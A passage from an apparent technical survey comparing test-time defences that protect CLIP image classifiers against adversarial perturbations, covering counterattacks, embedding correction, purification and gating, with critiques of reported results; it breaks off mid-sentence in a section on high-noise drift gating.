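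Hedge Defense changes the image in 20 steps that raise the cross-entropy loss for all candidate classes at once. It relies on the finding that the loss surface is smoother around the correct class, so the loss should rise more for the wrong classes. But that finding came from adversarially trained classifiers, and ordinary CLIP has not been adversarially trained.

### Test-time counterattack and false stability

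Xing and colleagues built test-time counterattack (TTC) on an odd observation. They added random noise n to clean and attacked images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

r = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ is the image encoder, and r = 0.2 means the noise moved the embedding by a fifth of its length. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, attacked images moved less than clean ones. With stronger noise, attacked images moved disproportionately far, while the movement of clean images grew steadily. Xing and colleagues call this false stability.

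Their explanation treats the encoder as linear for small noise n, so the drift is roughly ‖Jn‖, where J is the matrix of the encoder's slopes. PGD has already moved the image along the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and random noise has almost no component along that direction. But this is equally true of noise on a clean image, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the encoder should respond less in all the other directions. The measurements, taken on 100 images from each of 16 datasets, are stronger evidence for the effect than the derivation is.

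For each image, TTC takes four steps:

1. It draws random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel value and computes r.
2. If r is 0.2 or more, it treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise still added.
3. If r is lower, it starts from the noise and takes a few PGD steps that increase ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, keeping every |δᵢ| at or below 4/255.
4. It adds up the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and applies the sum to the image.

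The weights in the last step are

wⱼ = exp(2j) / Σᵢ exp(2i)

where j = 0 stands for the starting noise. With two PGD steps, the three weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the final perturbation dominates. The search uses no labels and no class texts. FARE runs nearly the same search during training to create its attacked images, whereas TTC runs it to undo an attack.

### Results on 16 datasets

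Xing and colleagues tested the methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 with PGD-10. They ran TTC for two steps against the smaller attack budget and five against the larger one. The table shows averages over 16 datasets.

| Method | Clean | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| TTE | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| Anti-adversary | 57.3 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
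| Hedge Defense | 56.6 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| TTC, two steps | 59.8 | 39.2 | not reported |
| TTC, five steps | 56.0 | not reported | 20.6 |

Random noise as strong as the counterattack has almost no effect, so TTC's gain comes from the direction of the perturbation, not its size. TTE is the only method that comes close to TTC at 1/255. It outperforms TTC on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, and does not reduce clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of four points across runs, while TTC's average hardly varied. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss function, TTC still reached 38.2% robust accuracy at 1/255.

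Clean accuracy falls much more on some datasets than the average suggests. On ImageNet it falls from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. On OxfordPets, five steps lower it from 87.4% to 64.7%. According to the supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, clean ImageNet images drift less under noise than those of other datasets, so more of them fall below the threshold of 0.2 and receive an unnecessary counterattack.

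EuroSAT, by contrast, lowers TTC's average loss of clean accuracy. TTC raises clean accuracy on these satellite images from 42.6% to 53.2%, but random noise alone gives exactly the same improvement. Without EuroSAT, the average loss is 2.6 points instead of 1.8 with two steps, and 6.6 instead of 5.5 with five.

A higher threshold makes TTC correct more images, both attacked and clean. At a threshold of 0.1, TTC averages 18.1% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 61.5% clean accuracy. At 0.4, robust accuracy rises to 44.5% and clean accuracy falls to 47.8%. Most of the gain in robustness comes from raising the threshold to 0.2, and raising it further causes most of the loss in clean accuracy.

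The number of steps is harder to choose because it depends on the attack. Fewer than three steps are enough on most datasets at 1/255, and further steps begin to damage the image, but attacks at 4/255 require more. Because a defender does not know the attacker's budget, Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps, which gives less than the 20.6% in the table against a strong attack.

### Why moving away is not enough

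TTC's objective favors any perturbation that moves the image embedding far from its starting point. The attacked cat photograph from earlier has a cosine of 0.24 for "cat" and 0.26 for "dog". A counterattack that lowers the dog cosine to 0.22 and leaves the cat cosine unchanged restores the right answer. Another could move the embedding just as far but worsen the error by lowering the cat cosine to 0.20 and leaving the dog cosine unchanged. TTC does not distinguish between the two because its objective doesn't use class text.

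TTC probably works as often as it does partly because of the attack's size and direction. TTC can change each pixel value by up to four times as much as an attack at 1/255, so the original photograph lies well within the region that TTC searches. The attacker also chose a direction in which the encoder is extremely sensitive, so reversing the attack is one of the quickest ways to move the embedding a long way. When the attack is at 4/255, the original photograph can lie at the very edge of the search region, which is consistent with TTC's much lower accuracy against attacks of that size.

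*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a mismatch of goals. The attacker increases the classification loss, whereas the counterattack increases a distance between embeddings. If PGD maximises that distance too narrowly, it can find perturbations that produce a large distance without neutralising the attack.

### Searching more widely

Their remedy, directional orthogonal counterattack (DOC), adds a random sideways component to each step. Let g be the gradient of the distance, scaled to length 1, and let q be a random vector. DOC removes the part of q that points along g and mixes the rest into the update:

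q⊥ = (q − (q · g) g) / ‖q − (q · g) g‖

d = g + λ q⊥

DOC then averages d with the directions of earlier steps and, like PGD, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of the result. Ordinary PGD therefore moves a pixel value with an almost zero gradient as far as one with a large gradient. The random sideways component mostly flips the steps of pixel values with small gradients, so DOC varies the perturbation without giving up the directions that move the embedding most.

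In tests by Jiang and colleagues with PGD-10 at 4/255, DOC averaged 31.0% robust accuracy on the same 16 datasets, compared with 21.2% for TTC. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 58.3% against 55.6%. The sideways component alone raised robust accuracy by about ten points but did not improve clean accuracy. The clean gain came from replacing TTC's threshold with a gradual weight, based on the average change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies of the image. Under AutoAttack, DOC's lead over TTC shrank to about four points (25.9% against 22.0%). DOC still performs poorly on ImageNet, where it lowers clean accuracy by 17.8 points.

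### Counterattacks on several views

Kim and Um (*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, 2026) attribute TTC's weakness to its starting from a single image, the one the attacker altered. Their method, MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack), makes copies of that image with small geometric changes, colour shifts, blur and noise. It then runs a counterattack on the original and each copy, and averages the cosine similarities of all the corrected images.

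MAC's search amounts to a separate counterattack on each view, although the name suggests that the views guide one another. MAC maximises the combined distance of all the embeddings from their starting points, and the square of this distance is a sum with one term per view. Each view's perturbation affects only its own term, and MAC combines the views only in the final average.

MAC also scales each counterattack by how badly corrupted the view seems to be. It applies another random transformation to the view, measures how far the embedding moves, and converts that distance into a weight between 0 and 1, so that a larger movement produces a stronger counterattack.

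This is the reverse of TTC's rule, which corrects an image when its embedding moves too little. Both rules can be right because the methods disturb the image differently. Weak noise leaves the attacker's pattern largely in place, whereas blurring or shifting the image breaks it up. Kim and Um found that the embedding moved steadily more under their transformations as the attack grew stronger. Jiang and colleagues describe a stable embedding as a sign of a clean image, yet their formula, like TTC's, gives stable images the strongest counterattack.

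On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, MAC kept 80.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, while TTC kept 26.3%. Both had about 91% accuracy on clean images. Much of MAC's lead may come from averaging, since a plain average over altered views gave considerable protection without any counterattack in the R-TPT experiments.

Self-calibrated consistency (SCC), another successor to TTC, uses CLIP's own predictions as a target. After a short counterattack, it combines the predictions for several views of the image into a provisional probability distribution over the classes. It then adjusts the image so that CLIP's predictions agree with that distribution and are similar across views. Unlike TTC, SCC moves the image towards a predicted class, but that prediction may be wrong.

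### A blurred copy as a guide

Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR) derives its correction target from the image itself. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while its higher frequencies carry edges and fine texture. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial perturbations depend heavily on the higher frequencies. In four CLIP encoders, 89% to 95% of the attack gradient's strength lay in the middle and high bands. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with 2/255.

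A blurred copy of an attacked image should therefore contain much less of the attack. CSR compares its embedding with that of the full image and leaves the image alone if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85. Otherwise, it looks for a perturbation of at most 4/255 that maximises

cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x_blurred)) − λ cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from its current position, as TTC does. CSR takes three steps and keeps the perturbation with the highest score.

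Classifying the blurred copy directly works less well than CSR, because blur also removes details that CLIP needs to tell similar classes apart. With ViT-B/16 and PGD-10 at 1/255, a low-pass filter alone averaged 34.5% robust and 56.7% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, while CSR averaged 58.1% robust and 62.9% clean. In the same test, TTC reached 24.5% robust accuracy and R-TPT reached 51.2%.

Nie and colleagues also ran CSR with each term switched off, which tests directly whether moving away is enough. The table shows robust accuracy for four groups of datasets.

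| Objective | General objects | Fine-grained | Scenes | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion only | 44.7 | 33.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Attraction only | 51.6 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 23.3 |
| Both | 69.8 | 65.3 | 44.6 | 40.3 |

Neither term alone is clearly better than the other, but the two together work far better than either. The test may slightly understate how well repulsion works alone. CSR starts from δ = 0, where the image's similarity to itself is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. If the repulsion-only version also started there, its first step was effectively random and only two of its three steps were useful.

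CSR's robust accuracy sometimes exceeds its clean accuracy. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, it classified 66.3% of attacked images correctly but only 63.0% of clean ones, and on a dataset of aircraft types the figures were 31.2% and 22.7%. Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images contain information about the boundaries between classes. The attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label, so a defence that reverses it can overshoot and bring the image closer to the correct class than the clean image was. An attacker who expected the reversal would not leave this information in the image, and clean images do not contain it, so part of CSR's robust accuracy is an artefact of the test.

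The paper's comparisons with TeCoA and FARE also need care, because both models lose almost no accuracy under attack. With 50-step PGD at 4/255, TeCoA's accuracy on general objects falls only from 66.3% to 65.1%, whereas in other papers, attacks computed against TeCoA's own weights cause far larger drops. Nie and colleagues evidently computed the attacked images against plain CLIP, so their results are not evidence that CSR is more robust than fine-tuning.

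CSR's lead over TTC also depends on whose figures one uses. On the smaller ViT-B/32, Nie and colleagues' group results average about 40.6% for CSR and 31.0% for TTC. Xing and colleagues reported 39.2% for TTC with the same model, datasets, attack type and budget, which would cut CSR's lead to less than two points. Results under stronger attacks differ even more. At 4/255, Nie and colleagues measured less than 1% for TTC under automatic PGD, while Jiang and colleagues measured 22.0% under what they call AutoAttack.

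CSR uses a blurred copy of the image to guide its correction. Blurring doesn't remove an attack that changes the colours of the whole picture, so the blurred copy steers the correction towards a wrong answer.

### Counterattacks on fine-tuned encoders

Image correction happens at inference, so a defender can add it to an encoder already made more robust by adversarial fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues tried this with encoders tuned on TinyImageNet. They computed each attack against the tuned weights, with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

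| Encoder | Clean, alone | Clean, with TTC | Robust, alone | Robust, with TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 39.8 | 26.5 | 29.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 41.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 49.9 | 20.0 | 33.9 |

FARE gains 13.9 points from TTC, while TeCoA and PMG-AFT gain two to three. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each encoder reacts to small changes in pixels. They measured this sensitivity and found that adversarial fine-tuning reduced it by orders of magnitude. An insensitive encoder is hard to attack, but a counterattack of 4/255 also barely moves its embedding. FARE keeps more of CLIP's sensitivity, so it is less robust by itself but TTC can improve it more. The loss of sensitivity also stops TTC's test for attacked images from working, so Xing and colleagues had to compute r with the original CLIP encoder.

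Jiang and colleagues saw similarly uneven gains when they added DOC to the three encoders, and they offer the same explanation.

Based on these numbers alone, fine-tuning seems to interfere with TTC. TTC on plain CLIP has higher robust accuracy (39.2%) and clean accuracy (59.8%) than any row of the table. But if an attacker bypasses TTC, plain CLIP's robust accuracy drops to 2.7%, while FARE still has 20.0% and TeCoA 26.5%.

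### ET3: lowering the energy of an image

A method presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026 works well with exactly the encoders that give TTC trouble. Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, introduced energy-guided test-time transformation (ET3), which changes the image so that its energy falls. For a classifier, energy usually means the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. With CLIP's scores, that is

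E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x), tₖ) / τ)

where tₖ is the text embedding of class k and τ is the temperature. The energy is low when the image matches at least one class text well. By default, ET3 takes two steps and limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value.

With this definition, ET3 resembles Anti-adversary. A step that lowers the energy pulls the image towards every class in proportion to its current probability. For the attacked cat photograph, the pull is weighted 88% towards "dog" and 12% towards "cat", so the formula alone gives no reason to expect the right answer. Any success must come from how the encoder responds to pixels. Mirza and colleagues argue that ET3 strengthens the features of the true class and amplifies robustness that the encoder already has.

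The ET3 paper's results with fine-tuned encoders fit this account. Its supplement gives averages over 14 datasets for ViT-B/32 under two automatic PGD attacks at 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean, alone | Clean, with ET3 | Robust, alone | Robust, with ET3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, tuned at 1/255 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| FARE, tuned at 1/255 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4/255 | 44.9 | 44.2 | 23.8 | 31.9 |
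| FARE, tuned at 4/255 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 21.2 | 28.5 |

The more robust encoders gain seven to eight points and the weaker ones about three. TeCoA benefits as much as FARE from ET3, which was not the case with TTC. The two sets of experiments use different encoders and attack budgets, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable, but ET3 clearly does not depend on the sensitivity that TeCoA's training removes.

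ET3 improves robust accuracy even when it can change each pixel value no more than the attack can. With both limited to 4/255, Mirza and colleagues found that ET3 raised the robust accuracy of a TeCoA-tuned ViT-L/14 from 32.9% to 39.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 56%.

ET3 also needs a list of class texts to compute the energy. The list can be the dataset's own classes or a general set, such as the roughly 21,000 labels of the full ImageNet collection. The long list gave slightly higher robustness but reduced clean accuracy more, especially with FARE. When Mirza and colleagues classified images with all 21,000 labels, FARE often assigned cats and dogs to classes such as "pet food", in which case lowering the energy strengthens the features of the wrong class.

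The word "provable" in the title refers to a proof that the transformation leads to correct classification under certain assumptions about the model and the image, which Mirza and colleagues call reasonable. The proof does not certify that a given image is safe from every perturbation within a budget. Even with ET3, the TeCoA encoder tuned at 4/255 misclassifies 68% of attacked images, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for those images.

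## Correcting the embedding instead of the image

CLIP classifies an image by its embedding alone, so a defence can also correct the embedding directly after the encoder has run. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the embedding has 512 numbers, while the image has 150,528 pixel values, nearly 300 times as many. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attack does its damage by corrupting the embedding, and that changing prompts or pixels can repair it only indirectly. Correcting the embedding also requires no backpropagation through the image encoder.

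The difficulty is knowing which way to move the embedding. If an attack puts a cat's embedding exactly where a dog photograph would land, the error can't be detected from the embedding's 512 numbers alone. Most methods therefore embed several altered copies of the image. CLIPure uses only the original embedding, and its inventors reported the best results of all, but they later found that they had tested it incorrectly.

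### AOM: moving towards a noisy copy

Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, found that simply adding Gaussian noise to attacked images greatly improved CLIP's accuracy. Their method, anchor-guided one-step linear movement (AOM), embeds several noisy copies of an image and averages the results to get an anchor, a. It then moves the image's embedding z along the line through the anchor:

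z′ = z + α (a − z)

The embedding reaches the anchor when α = 1 and moves past it when α is larger. The next table applies this to the attacked cat photograph, with hypothetical values for the anchor.

| Position | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| Anchor, α = 1 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Past the anchor, α = 1.4 | 0.247 | 0.246 |

The noise has undone part of the attack but not enough to change the answer. Continuing in the same direction restores "cat".

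Tong and colleagues reported an average gain of 9.77 points in robust accuracy on 16 datasets. Their finding about noise seems to contradict the TTC experiments, in which random noise of up to 4/255 had almost no effect. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) showed that the results differ because of the strength of the noise. They attacked a ViT-L/14 model with 100-step PGD at 4/255, which reduced its accuracy on eight datasets to 0.01%. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised this to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise worked equally well.

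They also tested AOM on the same model and datasets, using ten noisy copies per image.

| Setting | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| α = 1.0 | 62.3 | 58.9 |
| α = 1.2 | 57.5 | 71.1 |
| α = 1.4 | 53.9 | 73.7 |

At α = 1.4, AOM classifies attacked images far more accurately than clean ones, probably for the same reason as CSR. Reversing an attack can overshoot towards the correct class, whereas a clean image is only degraded by the noise. An attacker could therefore limit accuracy to 57.5% at α = 1.2 and 53.9% at α = 1.4 by submitting clean images. Going past the anchor improves the result of this test but not worst-case robustness.

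A single noise level also doesn't suit every attack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found that AOM-style correction needed little noise against weak attacks and more against strong ones, while more noise always cost clean accuracy. Their method sets the level for each image by measuring how far weak and strong noise move its embedding:

r = (d_strong − d_weak) / d_weak

σ = 0.03 + 0.042 r

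Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise that creates the anchor. If strong noise moves the embedding twice as far as weak noise, r is 1 and σ is 0.072, or about 18/255. If it moves the embedding five times as far, σ is 0.198, or about 50/255. Setting σ this way, together with a gate, kept robust accuracy at about 60% on 12 datasets for attacks from 1/255 to 16/255. The method trains no parameters, but its formula was fitted to attacked images from Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets.

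### CLIPure: making the embedding more typical

Purification means changing an attacked input until it looks like normal data, usually by following the gradient of its likelihood. Earlier methods changed the image's pixels and used a generative model to estimate the likelihood. CLIPure (Zhang et al., ICLR 2025) changes the image's embedding instead.

Their argument for this choice starts from a mathematical model of the attack. They describe an attack as a random process that gradually turns clean images into attacked ones, and purification as the same process run backwards. The purification risk R is the divergence between the two processes, and they derive this lower bound for it:

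R ≥ ½ E[‖∇ log p(x_adv)‖²] σ² Δt − KL(p(x_adv) ‖ p(x_clean))

The first term measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes around attacked inputs. The second measures how much the distribution of attacked inputs differs from that of clean ones. Here σ is the amount of randomness in the process and Δt is a short time interval. By this formula, purification should work best where the likelihood is smooth and the two distributions differ widely. Zhang and colleagues expect CLIP's embedding space to be smoother than pixel space. They measured the second term on 512 ImageNet images and found it several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels.

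The minus sign before the second term appears to be an error. The proof begins with the logarithm of a ratio of two products, which splits into a sum of two logarithms, so the KL term should be added. Attacked inputs that stand out would then raise the bound. Even with the minus sign, a small lower bound would not show that the risk is small. The measurement is also limited because the attacks targeted undefended CLIP and were not designed to produce typical-looking embeddings. Xu and Sun's 2025 review calls CLIPure theoretically grounded and AOM and TTC heuristic, but the theory gives CLIPure little real advantage.

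CLIPure has two versions, which estimate the likelihood differently. CLIPure-Diff uses a component of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, that learned to produce CLIP image embeddings by removing noise from them. The method adds random noise ε to the embedding z and measures how well this component predicts the noise:

log p(z) ≈ −E ‖ε_predicted − ε‖² + constant

A small prediction error means the embedding looks typical. The component also receives the embedding of the text "a photo of a.", which names no class.

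CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It uses the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of the blank text "a photo of a." in place of the log-likelihood. The idea is that normal photographs match this text more closely than attacked images do.

### One update in two dimensions

Both versions rescale the embedding to length 1 at every step, because cosine similarity ignores length. Without the rescaling, Zhang and colleagues struggled to get above 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

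Suppose the blank text's embedding is b = (1, 0) and the image's embedding is u = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. For vectors of length 1, the gradient of the cosine is

g = b − (u · b) u = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This is at right angles to u, so it changes the direction of the embedding. A step of size 0.5 gives

u + 0.5 g = (0.92, 0.56)

Dividing by the length, 1.077, gives (0.85, 0.52). The cosine with the blank text has risen from 0.6 to 0.85, as intended.

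CLIPure, however, takes ten steps of size 30. The first moves the embedding to (19.8, −13.6), or (0.82, −0.57) after rescaling, which is past the blank text. The second brings it back to (0.61, 0.79), almost where it started. After ten steps, the embedding is only about four degrees from its original direction.

The calculation also holds in 512 dimensions, because every step stays in the plane that contains u and b. The final embedding is therefore always a combination pu + qb, and its score for a class with text embedding tₖ is proportional to

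p (u · tₖ) + q (b · tₖ)

The first part ranks the classes exactly as undefended CLIP does if p is positive. The second gives higher scores to class texts that resemble the blank text, whatever the image shows. If "cat" and "dog" resemble the blank text equally, CLIPure-Cos can't correct the wrong answer "dog" to "cat".

### CLIPure's results and their correction

The original results were far better than one would expect from this geometry. With ViT-L/14, CLIPure-Cos reached 72.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 and 91.1% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, at 8/255. CLIPure-Diff reached 65.0% and 88.0%. The best previous result in the ImageNet comparison was 59.6%, from a model trained on attacked ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues used two automatic PGD attacks with 100 steps and described these tests as adaptive.

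The current version of the paper withdraws that description, stating that the setup "does not constitute a genuine adaptive attack" and led to gradient obfuscation. To attack the whole defence, PGD has to backpropagate the loss through all ten purification steps. Each step already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. The software computes this only if a setting is enabled, and Zhang and colleagues had left it off, so PGD used incomplete gradients.

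In the original results, CLIPure-Diff scored 65.9% on a dataset of car models against attacks at 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255. This was a warning sign, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an effective attack should do at least as much damage with it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to random sampling.

They repeated the tests at 8/255 with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, on 512 images from each of 13 datasets.

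| Method | Clean | Robust, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 73.48 | 3.61 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73.45 | 3.56 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 71.14 | 59.89 |

CLIPure-Cos gives almost no protection. Its original score on CIFAR-10 was 91.1%, but the corrected figure is 3.32% in the paper's text and 3.71% in its table. Zhang and colleagues explain that its clean accuracy is high because the embedding swings back and forth, as in the example above, and returns close to its starting point after an even number of steps.

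CLIPure-Diff withstands Square Attack, possibly in part because it draws fresh random noise for each image, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from repeated queries. Zhang and colleagues then used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), an attack that computes gradients by replacing a hard-to-differentiate part of the defence with a simpler stand-in. Robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. They conclude that both versions are fundamentally vulnerable to attackers with full access to the model and its defence.

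The current version still contradicts this in places. Its closing summary calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust", and an older table lists 94.6% and 93.5% under BPDA for the method's two versions on CIFAR-10. The new comparison with fine-tuned encoders is also unusable. It gives FARE and TeCoA identical clean accuracies on every dataset, averaging 73.45%, but the paper's earlier table lists 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA. The rows labelled FARE and TeCoA therefore probably show plain CLIP.

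### COLA: projecting onto the class texts

COLA uses the texts that describe the classes to correct the image's embedding. Zhu and colleagues embed 50 descriptions per class, including the usual template, and use a singular value decomposition to find the 256 directions that account for most of the variation in these text embeddings. Projecting the image's embedding onto these directions removes the part that lies outside them.

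Write x for the clean embedding, and split the attack's effect on it into a part δ_in inside the text space and a part δ_out at right angles to it. The projection P then gives

P(x + δ_in + δ_out) = P(x) + δ_in

Only δ_out disappears. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and the text space is the set of all vectors whose third number is zero. Let "cat" be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "dog" be (0.6, 0.8, 0).

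| Embedding | Dot product with "cat" | Dot product with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.5, 0.4, 0) | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Attacked, (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Projected, (0.4, 0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The projection removes the largest part of the attack, but the answer is still "dog". Projection never changes the answer when the class texts lie entirely in the text space, because the component it removes is at right angles to every text and so contributed nothing to the dot products. It does shorten the embedding, which increases the size of all the cosines by the same factor and makes the image look better matched to the texts.

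In COLA itself, projection can change the answer because the 256 directions don't fully capture the text embeddings, and because COLA projects each of five views of the image separately, which changes how much each view contributes. But in an ablation by Zhu and colleagues, adding projection to the rest of the method raised robust accuracy under PGD by only up to about three points. They also offer two proofs that projection helps. One concerns the similarity between pairs of images and assumes that clean image embeddings already lie in the text space. The other concludes that projection widens the margin between the correct class and the closest incorrect class. But scaling up all the cosines, as in the example, widens the margin of a right answer without correcting a wrong one.

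Most of COLA's robustness must therefore come from its other part, which uses optimal transport to match the five views with the 50 descriptions of each class. RITA uses the same kind of matching, but COLA gives views and descriptions different weights. Zhu and colleagues say that confident views count for more, but their printed formula gives more weight to uncertain ones. The difference matters under attack, when the unaltered view can be confident and wrong.

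The next table compares COLA with TTC on ImageNet, using ViT-B/32 and ten-step attacks at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | Robust, PGD | Robust, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 62.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| TTC | 51.7 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
| COLA | 62.8 | 50.0 | 42.3 |

COLA's ten-point lead under PGD shrinks to about four points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but COLA avoids TTC's large loss of clean accuracy. At 4/255, robust accuracy on nine other datasets averages 24.6% for COLA and 16.7% for TTC. The paper's text gives COLA's gains over TTC on three of these datasets as more than 50 points, but its table shows only 6 to 11.

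The results also vary greatly with the model. On the nine datasets under PGD, COLA averages 46.2% robust accuracy with ViT-B/32, but only 20.7% with ViT-B/16 and 24.6% with the larger ViT-L/14. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the drop, and they leave attackers who adapt to COLA to future research.

### T-VSS: steering within a small visual subspace

Jang and colleagues, whose method appeared in June 2026, derive the direction from differences between views of the same image. Test-time visual subspace steering (T-VSS) works in four steps:

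1. The encoder embeds the original image and 63 altered copies.
2. T-VSS subtracts the original's embedding from each of the others and finds the few directions that account for 90% of these differences.
3. It adds one shared shift along these directions to all 64 embeddings. A single gradient step chooses the shift that lowers the average entropy of the predictions, with more weight on views that resemble their neighbours.
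4. It averages the predictions of the shifted views, using the same weights.

Jang and colleagues call T-VSS test-time adaptation because it learns a few coefficients for each image. But these coefficients change only the embedding, not the weights or prompts, so T-VSS is as borderline as TTC by the survey's criteria.

The design of T-VSS is based on measurements of 50,000 ImageNet images. With ViT-B/16, the attack shifted the embeddings of an image's altered copies in partly the same direction, which suggested using a shared correction. Describing the differences between the embeddings of the image and its copies took 8.6 directions on average for clean images but only 1.5 for attacked ones. For many attacked images, T-VSS therefore searches along a single line. That line probably runs close to the average embedding of the altered copies, which would make T-VSS similar to AOM, with entropy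 determining how far to move. Su and Balogh's ATAC also corrects the embedding along the average shift that altered copies produce.

The table gives averages over eight datasets. Test-time padding (TTP) is a rival method that adds an adjustable border to the image. The attack budget was 1/255 for ResNet-50 and 4/255 for the other two models. None of the attacks was adapted to the defences.

| Method | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, robust |
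|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over views | 50.6 | 40.4 | 58.4 | 31.8 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| R-TPT | 53.7 | 45.2 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 68.4 | 49.6 |
| TTP | 53.1 | 38.1 | 61.2 | 42.9 | 68.9 | 51.6 |
| T-VSS | 52.2 | 48.5 | 60.4 | 45.8 | 68.1 | 53.8 |

T-VSS has the highest robust accuracy on all three models, but its lead over TTP on the two ViT models comes entirely from the car and aircraft datasets. On the other six datasets, TTP averages 48.7% with ViT-B/16 and T-VSS averages 47.9%. With ResNet-50, T-VSS still leads both other methods when the car and aircraft datasets are excluded.

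With ViT-B/16, steering the embedding raises robust accuracy from 38.4% to 45.8%. This gain is much larger than the one R-TPT got from prompt tuning in its own test, which used a different model. The choice of directions also matters, since steering along the same number of random directions gave 38.2%, no better than not steering at all.

However, T-VSS brings the embedding only slightly closer to its original position. With ViT-B/16, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an attacked image and its clean version rises from 0.347 to 0.374. This is often enough to change the predicted class, but a system that uses the embedding directly, such as a chat model, would still receive a badly distorted one.

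## Detecting attacked images so that clean ones are left alone

Correcting an image or its embedding helps when an attack has displaced the embedding. The same correction can push a clean image into the wrong class, because its embedding is usually already in the right place. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues applied TTC's counterattack to every image, without TTC's own test for attacks. Average accuracy on clean images across eight datasets fell from 76.1% to 21.3%.

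A gate limits this damage by testing each image and correcting only those that look attacked. A false alarm sends a clean image to be corrected, which matters only if the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. A miss leaves an attacked image uncorrected, and CLIP then almost always misclassifies it.

### How much a gate is worth

If q is the share of inputs that are attacked, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

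The next table applies this formula to the TTC results in *Beyond False Stability*, which used 100-step PGD at 4/255 on a ViT-L/14 model. The last column uses the paper's own gate.

| Share of inputs attacked | No defence | TTC on every image | TTC with its own gate | TTC with the new gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.1 | 21.3 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| 1% | 75.3 | 21.8 | 61.8 | 73.2 |
| 10% | 68.5 | 26.3 | 62.5 | 72.8 |
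| 50% | 38.1 | 46.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 69.6 |

The three versions of TTC differ by little more than one point on attacked images, so the gates miss few attacks that TTC could have corrected. The differences come almost entirely from clean images. Using TTC without a gate is better than using no defence only if more than about 44% of inputs are attacked. The break-even point is 17% with TTC's own gate and 4% with the new gate. Many papers summarise a defence by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacked. That share is far too high for most systems, so the average understates the harm from false alarms.

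When attacks are rare, most of the images a gate flags are clean. The new gate flags 9.7% of clean images. If 100 of 10,000 images were attacked, it would flag about 956 clean images and at most 100 attacked ones, so roughly nine in ten corrections would be unnecessary.

### High-noise drift gating

Malik and colleagues found that false stability, on which TTC's gate relies, holds only under weak noise. As the noise gets stronger, the embeddings of attacked images start to move more than those of clean ones, and the gap between the two groups becomes much wider. Their gate, released in June 2026, measures

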